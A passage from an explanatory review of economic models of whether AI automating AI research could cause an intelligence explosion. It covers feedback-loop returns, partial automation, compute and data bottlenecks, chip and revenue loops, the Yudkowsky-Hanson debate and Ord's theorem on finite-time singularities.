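They set r to 1, because efficiency, research staff and chips for experiments all seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they assume that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by as much as doubling its training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling, so raising a model's score by one point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 1/6.5, or about 15%. When r is 1, research effort has to rise as fast as efficiency to keep progress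 from slowing, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in the report Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

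The 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in a survey of technical workers, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. If staff account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, making the staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

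However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may be adding more. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r, which in turn depends on the disputed growth rate of efficiency. The table keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples every year.

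| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

With Ho's best guess of 10-fold growth, 9% would be enough, and the conclusion would reverse. That combination is probably too generous, because it pairs a recent, high estimate of progress with an older estimate of growth in research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

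Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of an extra point without asking engineers. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the effect equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how well improving the AI substitutes for running more of it. Estimates from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers for an extra point to raise research effort by 15%. No company publishes that share. On this calculation, the loop is probably well below the threshold today but would strengthen as companies spend a larger share of their budgets on AI researchers.

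### Data and experiments that would help

Companies already have some of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of efficiency growth. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Each figure would replace an assumption in the calibration.

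Past data can't separate the contribution of ideas from that of chips, but an experiment could. A company could randomly vary how much labour and computing power its research teams get, and compare their progress. Replacing some of the people with AI agents would make the experiment cheaper. Repeating Gundlach's comparisons with much larger models would show whether efficiency gains keep growing with scale. A randomized trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model would test the 9% figure without relying on engineers' self-reports.

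The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If managers expected little from more researchers alone, that would suggest that estimates of r based on counting researchers attribute to researchers gains that came from computing power.

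## When AI can do only part of the research

The equation for a software intelligence explosion assumes that AI does every research task. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company doesn't yet have a system that can design its own successor.

As AI speeds up some research tasks, the tasks that still need people take up a larger share of the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 10% of a program's running time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, improving the other 90% can make the program at most ten times as fast.

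Estimates of how strongly this limits AI research differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it has observed.

### The ceiling from the remaining tasks

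*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large number of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is near 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. If σ is higher, a team could, for example, make up for poor judgement about which ideas to test by running many more tests.

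Suppose that AI labour is unlimited. Research output, compared with what the same people produce without AI, then has a ceiling:

ceiling = (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

Part of the gain comes from researchers switching tasks. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. That is the whole gain if σ is near 0, but if σ is 0.61, AI's unlimited work on the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage of human work, which multiplies output by a further factor of 37.

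The formula assumes that researchers can switch tasks without loss. In practice, a good programmer whose work AI has taken over might be mediocre at choosing research questions. If researchers couldn't switch tasks at all, the ceiling at 90% automation would be 37 instead of 370 for σ = 0.61, and there would be no gain for σ near 0.

Research output approaches the ceiling slowly. With σ = 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, output rises 68-fold when AI labour is worth 100 times the human workforce, about 210-fold at 1,000 times and 315-fold at 10,000 times. Progress speeds up less than output does because parallel work overlaps. If λ is 0.6, a 370-fold increase in research output makes progress about 35 times as fast.

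The value of σ matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from the GATE model, which bases it on how easily machines replace workers in the wider economy. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, prefers a value equivalent to 0.5, the median of estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Those estimates come from how people on research teams complement each other, so they may not apply to people working with AI.

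Benjamin Jones calculates that, with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive AI could speed up research at most 225-fold if it took over 90% of human research tasks, but only 4-fold if it took over 25%. These limits are 2.25 times those from Tadepalli's formula because Jones also assumes that existing research machines, which account for a third of the budget, become infinitely productive.

Jones also argues from experience that σ is low. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if such calculations were only 5% of the work, the ceiling would be about 1.14 even with σ at 0.61.

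### Capability and efficiency

These ceilings hold for a fixed α, but α rises as AI improves. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much AI labour each chip supplies on those tasks.

In Charles Jones's equation, enough average researchers can always replace an exceptional one, but in Tadepalli's model, extra researchers don't help with a task that none of them can do.

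With fixed numbers of people and chips, an explosion in this model requires both of these conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Here η is the percentage by which a 1% advance in AI technology raises the labour each chip supplies, and μ is the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As before, λ measures duplication and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The efficiency returns are the same as r in the fully automated model, except that they concern how efficiently AI runs rather than how efficiently it is trained. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

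If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks AI can't do limit research output and growth slows. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. For example, if the chips supply three times as much labour as the human staff, output can't exceed four times what the people produce alone, and automating more than 75% of the tasks adds nothing.

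In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. With σ = 0.61, that share has to fall by about 24% each time cumulative research effort doubles. This helps with forecasting an explosion, because the speed of automation is easier to measure than the distance to full automation.

### Estimating the two returns

On efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the AI labour each chip supplies grows about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. Measured in logarithms, the first growth rate is 1.07 times the second.

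Capability is harder to estimate because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses task lengths instead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more training compute.

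To convert a time horizon into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The human-only share is then the share of working time spent on tasks longer than the horizon. For long tasks, Tadepalli assumes that this share follows a Pareto tail, proportional to T^(−k), where T is the horizon in hours, and estimates k at 1.31 from METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tasks longer than eight hours account for 37% of the working time in METR's sample, so doubling the horizon from eight hours to 16 would cut the human-only share to 15%, and another doubling would cut it to 6%.

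These inputs give capability returns of 3.45. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

As Tadepalli points out, the 49% depends on how wide a range each input gets, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing which condition is likely to fail. Efficiency alone prevents an explosion in 37% of them and capability alone in 7%. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

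The main estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1 that reasonable changes to the calculation can move it above or below 1. Half of its weight comes from the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and the other half comes from three estimates of training efficiency. One of these three counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and comes to about 9% a year. Leaving it out would raise the main estimate to about 1.26. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower the main estimate to about 0.8.

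The capability returns look safer, but they depend on an estimate of k that uses only the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour reduces k from 1.31 to 0.52. Either that change or setting σ to 0 would reduce the capability returns to between 1.3 and 1.4. Both together would reduce them to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion. The main estimate of 3.45 is also higher than the median simulation, 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.

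The simulations also assume that task length is the right measure of difficulty. METR's tasks are clearly scoped and automatically scored. Deciding which hypothesis to pursue may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming. If the hardest tasks are often short, AI with a longer time horizon will automate less research than Tadepalli estimates.

The model also leaves out the limit that available compute places on experiments, which makes an explosion look too easy. But it treats outstanding work on a task as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work, so an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient one. If such judgement made research much faster, the model would underestimate the chance of an explosion.

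### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

Even if AI research accelerates, AI may not improve any faster at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper without getting better at running a project or advising a client.

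Whether broad ability accelerates too depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to it. Suppose efficiency doubles after 12 months, then after another six and then after another three. If every doubling adds 10 points to some measure of broad ability, that ability accelerates. If the doublings add 10, 5 and 2.5 points, it rises by a steady 10 points a year.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. A program can often easily check whether a change to an algorithm helps, which gives AI plenty of feedback to learn from, while good data for many other kinds of work is scarce. They imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry while it improves slowly in messier fields. This unevenness might not last, because an AI working on narrow problems could discover a way to learn from far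 fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

But not all easily checked tasks have sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of public discoveries in several fields. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Optimizing algorithms is also work that a program can usually check, and it is the kind that feeds back into AI research. But none of seven records of progress in optimizing algorithms, including that of the chess engine Stockfish, showed a clear acceleration.

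METR suggests several possible explanations, including that people have spent more on using AI to look for flaws. AI companies may also be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret, in which case an acceleration inside those companies would not show up in the public record.

### Growth spurts

Efficiency growth can accelerate for a while and then slow down if AI improves only one part of an algorithm. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute used by that process cuts the total from 100 to 75, which raises overall efficiency by 33%. Halving it again raises overall efficiency by 20%, and a third halving raises it by only 11%. Even if the improved process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double.

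Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when the process AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost, unless AI starts to improve that process too. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. If the code that runs a calculation already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make the calculation at most twice as fast.

New AI models could cause a series of such spurts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but reach only the lower branches. When a company releases a better model, its agents soon find most of the improvements within their reach. Progress then falls back to the pace of human researchers until the next model can reach higher. Running the same agent again doesn't help much, because it has already found most of the improvements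 it can.

Tadepalli objects that this model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out efficiency. But the early evidence fits the view that AI can do only part of the research. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. It found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most were small adjustments to settings.

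Cunningham and Shetty found the same pattern in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible. The two AI contributions they describe in detail each made training about 1% faster, while Muon, a new training method devised by people, cut the time by 21%. They estimate that agents at the time could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before running out of improvements.

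Agents have become more capable since then, and a single measure could show how much more they can achieve. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the research budget above which people produce more improvement per dollar than AI agents do. In the nanoGPT contest, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If the expenditure horizon rises with each new model, agents are finding improvements that used to require people.

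A series of spurts could still become self-sustaining. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, this happens if doubling the length of tasks that agents can handle lets them find enough improvements to more than double it again for the next generation. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents. If there are many, each generation can handle longer tasks than the last without help from people, but if the next improvements are much harder to find, agents stall until people discover them.

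## Limits from chips, experiments and data

Even AI agents that could think of every remaining improvement would need chips to test their ideas. A company could easily have more AI researchers than experiments for them to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) the company can generate in a day by the 500,000 that models used, on average, in research tasks of up to eight hours.

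In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final training runs, and an advanced chip cost about $2 an hour to rent. If 2 million AI researchers shared that budget, each could use one chip for about three hours a day, or about 18 minutes a day if there were 20 million. Most of them would spend most of their time waiting for results, and adding another million would mainly lengthen the wait.

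### How much computing goes to experiments

Epoch AI derived the 2024 figure from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

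Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

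These figures show that companies value experiments highly, but not that adding researchers without adding chips would be useless. They do show that redirecting chips from final training runs would have done little to ease the limit on computing for other research. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more computing for that research.

Research computing has also been growing fast, which makes it hard to tell how much it limits progress. OpenAI's spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company links the record to its coding agents but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It calls compute "another gating factor" that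 may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### When more researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu put chips for experiments into Jones's equation. In the notation used here, their version is:

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and AI, and F combines the two into research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, L grows as efficiency improves but K doesn't. Whether progress accelerates without limit then depends on σ:

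| σ between chips and researchers | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research spending is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |

If σ is above 1, researchers can replace chips well enough that chips eventually stop mattering, and the condition is the same as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1 and labour accounts for a third of research spending, r has to be above 3.

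If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes the next percentage improvement easier to find (β below 0). Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible. If it were true, a human research team of constant size could produce an explosion without AI.

The ceiling can be very low. Their formula implies that unlimited AI labour raises research effort by at most the following factors:

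| σ | Chips are half of research spending | Chips are two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.61 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 38 |

These ceilings are far lower than those for tasks that only people can do, because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, while the stock of chips stays fixed as AI adds labour. But AI labour can make a big difference even if σ is below 1. At 0.9, research effort could rise 38-fold or more before progress slowed.

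### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as wages rose and the cost of a computation fell between 2014 and 2024. If a 1% rise in wages relative to computing costs leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

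They first measured K as the raw amount of computation available for research, and estimated σ at 2.58. On this measure, researchers substitute well for chips, so an explosion could happen without more chips if r is above 1.

They then measured K as the number of experiments a company could run with models as large as its latest ones. This time σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

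The answers differ because computation got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they were buying raw computation, they were switching from labour to something cheaper, which suggests that computation can substitute for labour. If they were buying frontier experiments, they spent more on them despite the rising price, which suggests that labour could not easily replace them.

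Whitfill and Wu don't know which measure is right. The data for raw computation are better, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that measure were correct. The contrast between the two measures remained when they left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data. But a different way of calculating compute prices reduced the estimate for raw computation to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to say confidently whether the true value is above or below it.

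Their weakest data are for research compute. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's figures for the same year imply nine dollars of other research computing for every dollar spent on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the method uses only changes over time, but nobody has shown that the ratio stayed constant. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive.

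### Ways around the queue

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of the software loop and the paper by Chan and colleagues, has argued that AI researchers could do much more with the same chips.

Researchers could run smaller experiments, since they already use the results of small models to predict how large ones will perform. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed gain doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion, because the number of experiments jumps once and then stops growing while the number of AI researchers keeps rising. To change it, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the newest models, and some methods work only at scale. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, for instance, was four times as large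 in training runs 30 times the size, so a team that tested it only on small models would have badly underrated it.

Automated researchers could also choose experiments better. They could read the entire research literature, stop failing runs early and notice when an experiment addresses the wrong question. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. But even perfect prediction would save only a limited number of experiments. When Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to a small model, around 20 helped. An agent that knew in advance which ones would help could have run about 20 tests instead of 700. Beyond that, better judgement would help only by suggesting better ideas.

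More efficient code could also get more out of existing chips. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of a final training run uses between 15% and 35% of a chip's peak capacity. Experiments probably use less, because chips are idle between runs, after crashes and while researchers look for bugs. Code that used all of the capacity would make a run that now uses 15% almost seven times as fast, but this would be a one-time gain.

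Better training algorithms have no such obvious limit. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency let a company run twice as many useful experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then double whatever the value of σ, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1, as in the simpler model. Whitfill and Wu object that a more efficient algorithm also makes the final model more capable, so the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier stays the same. The compute objection therefore depends heavily on whether researchers have to experiment on models about as capable as the newest one. If they can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, which get cheaper every year, a shortage of compute need not stop an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on whether they can to be mixed.

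Davidson also doubts that estimates of σ from ordinary industry apply to AI research. Values such as 0.5 and 0.61 come from businesses and research teams in which the balance between people and equipment changes gradually, while full automation could quickly multiply research labour by thousands. This is an equally good reason to distrust the low values and 2.58. Taken literally, any σ above 1 means that enough researchers could make progress without experiments. Some work needs few chips, such as writing better instructions and tools for a finished model, but it seems unlikely that all AI research could be done with so few.

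For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, while experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog. They disagreed about whether better experimental design would help a little or a great deal.

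The interviewers recruited five people through their professional networks, so the sample is small and may be unrepresentative, and the answers date from March 2024. Still, even the lowest guess would fit ten years of progress into five, and the highest would fit it into six months. The replies support a large, one-time speedup more strongly than acceleration that continues indefinitely on the same chips.

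### Training data

AI models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are more capable than they are.

Companies already have a partial solution in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own checked attempts. Much of AI research suits this method too, because its results are easy to check. One researcher Forethought interviewed proposed that a company could also organise a very large number of AI workers to make scientific progress together, then train the next model to imitate what the group produced. If the group is better than any single member, each generation starts from a higher level.

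However, generating attempts and checking them takes chips, so using generated data partly replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of compute. The checks are essential because unchecked answers alone don't show which ones are right. In robotics, biology and fusion research, checking an answer requires a physical test, which AI can't speed up just by thinking faster. Another interviewee concluded that AI labour might be most useful in these fields for building laboratories that return results quickly.

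AI can also get more out of existing data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much past progress came from this. One group of researchers found that most algorithmic improvements extract more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", by which he means better filtering of internet text and large purchases of specialised material. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce much of the specialised material. If Millidge is right, recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI can keep making better data. That seems likely in fields where results can be checked easily and reliably, and doubtful elsewhere, so data limits are more likely to confine an explosion to some fields than to prevent one. Whether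 learning from human data also limits how capable AI can become is a separate question.

### More chips

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the stock has been growing for decades. Even if experiments limit research so much that extra AI labour adds nothing, efficiency can grow at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If r is 1 and experiment compute triples every year, efficiency also triples every year, which is roughly the recent pace. A compute bottleneck would therefore prevent an explosion without causing a plateau, as long as companies kept buying chips and didn't use all of them for larger final training runs.

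AI can help increase the supply of chips by designing better ones, which it already does to a limited extent, and by earning money to buy more. It can also help manufacture them, eventually with robots that build and run the factories. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Past returns to research were much higher for chips than for most software, and building another factory doesn't require new discoveries. But factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

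None of these loops has to be strong enough alone. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, only their combined strength has to outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI and get, in simplified notation:

S + y(t + q) > 1

Here S is the strength of the software loop, and y is the percentage by which revenue rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The other two terms, t and q, measure how much capability rises when the company spends that money. Having 1% more training chips and data raises capability by t percent. Having 1% more AI researchers and chips for experiments leads to better algorithms, which eventually raise capability by q percent.

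An example with partly invented numbers shows how the loops combine. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.56, an estimate that is based on Anthropic's survey and is probably too high. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point brought in 10% more revenue, doubling the training chips would raise revenue by 54%, giving the loop between chips and revenue a strength of 0.62. Both strengths are below 1, so neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, with a combined strength of 1.18.

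The invented 10% is the least certain part. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth comes from customers learning to use existing models, and investors rather than customers still pay for most of the companies' spending. The condition also assumes that chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue. This is reasonable for one company, which can triple its orders without much effect on prices. OpenAI, for example, has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The assumption is much less reasonable for the whole industry, whose capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If that also tripled every year, it would reach $27 trillion after three years, almost as much as the United States now produces in a year.

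Spending could keep rising at such a rate only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI expects that speeding up chip production would require "dramatic economic changes". Local opposition is also an obstacle, since developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The chip and revenue loops may be stronger than the software loop in the long run, but they depend on many more things, including economic growth and local acceptance of data centres.

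### One project or the whole economy

This dependence was central to a 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that one project could build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that projects get most of what they use from others, by buying tools and parts and borrowing ideas, and that their own discoveries leak out. He expected AI to improve through many small advances made in different places, so the whole economy would speed up together and no single project would pull far ahead.

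One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools. It invented the mouse, but other people adopted its inventions and the laboratory never pulled ahead of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had sped up only a small part of the work and left the researchers' brains as they were. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking would speed up nearly all of the work.

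So far, AI has developed much as Hanson expected. The leading companies depend on outside chipmakers, data suppliers and investors, and their advances spread quickly. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, which a competitor can use as training data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models are only four months behind the best private ones.

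But a company can also buy what it needs from the rest of the economy and keep its best algorithms to itself. If its research then became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Competitors could still catch up by automating their own research, if they had enough chips. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if progress needs ever more chips and outside data, which no company can produce alone, and weakest if better software is enough, because one company's existing data centres might then supply everything an explosion needs. Hanson himself suggested that growth could accelerate until the world economy doubles every month or faster.

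## How long each round of improvement takes

In the calculation that Chalmers quoted, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord gives this as a simple version of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which starts with computing costs that halve every four years. Once AIs working as researchers match the whole community of human computer scientists, the workforce is twice as large and costs halve every two years.

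In Solomonoff's model, spending on computers adds AI researchers, and a larger workforce makes computers cheaper sooner. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the entire human research community at starting prices, the workforce becomes infinite after 4.6 years. This takes 11 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff wrote that an infinity like this usually means the equations have broken down, but he still thought the workforce would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

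The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that still leads to infinity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate that rises with their speed. Growth is exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, and singular if speed rises with the square of knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then narrowed the gap between the two. For example, compare these equations, both starting from x = 1:

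dx/dt = x^1.1

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

In the first equation, x becomes infinite at time 10, while in the second it always stays finite. But at time 5, x is 1,024 in the first and about 10^64 in the second. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is at any earlier date.

### Ord's theorem

These equations are continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish a training run or manufacture a chip before the better system can do any research. Ord therefore models progress as a series of separate rounds.

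Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, the lengths of the successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts that each round adds to ability. According to Ord's theorem, ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
- **Boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

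The proof has three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the boundlessness condition fails, the gains from all the rounds add up to a finite total, so ability stays bounded even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by some finite date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

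For a singularity to occur, generation times have to shrink toward zero, but that alone isn't enough. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4 years. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take two years in total.

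The condition on ability is much easier to meet. Ability could rise by 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and it would still eventually pass every limit. If each round takes half as long as the one before, even these shrinking gains lead to a singularity.

Even very strong improvement doesn't lead to a singularity, where ability becomes infinite in a finite time, if the rounds have a fixed length. Suppose every round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. The doubling time shrinks toward zero, but ability is finite on every date. The continuous version of the same model would reach a singularity. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case once progress comes in rounds, although it needs a very particular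 formula in continuous models.

Li, Gao and colleagues proved something similar in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) for a version of Jones's equation with AI labour. They assumed that AI researchers benefit from an improvement only after a fixed delay, such as the time a company needs to deploy it. Any delay, however short, rules out a singularity for every value of r. The result might not hold if some improvements took effect immediately.

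Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.4, the total number of efficiency doublings eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A thousandfold improvement by some date would then become about a millionfold 6.4 months later and a trillionfold after another 6.4 months.

### A faster exponential

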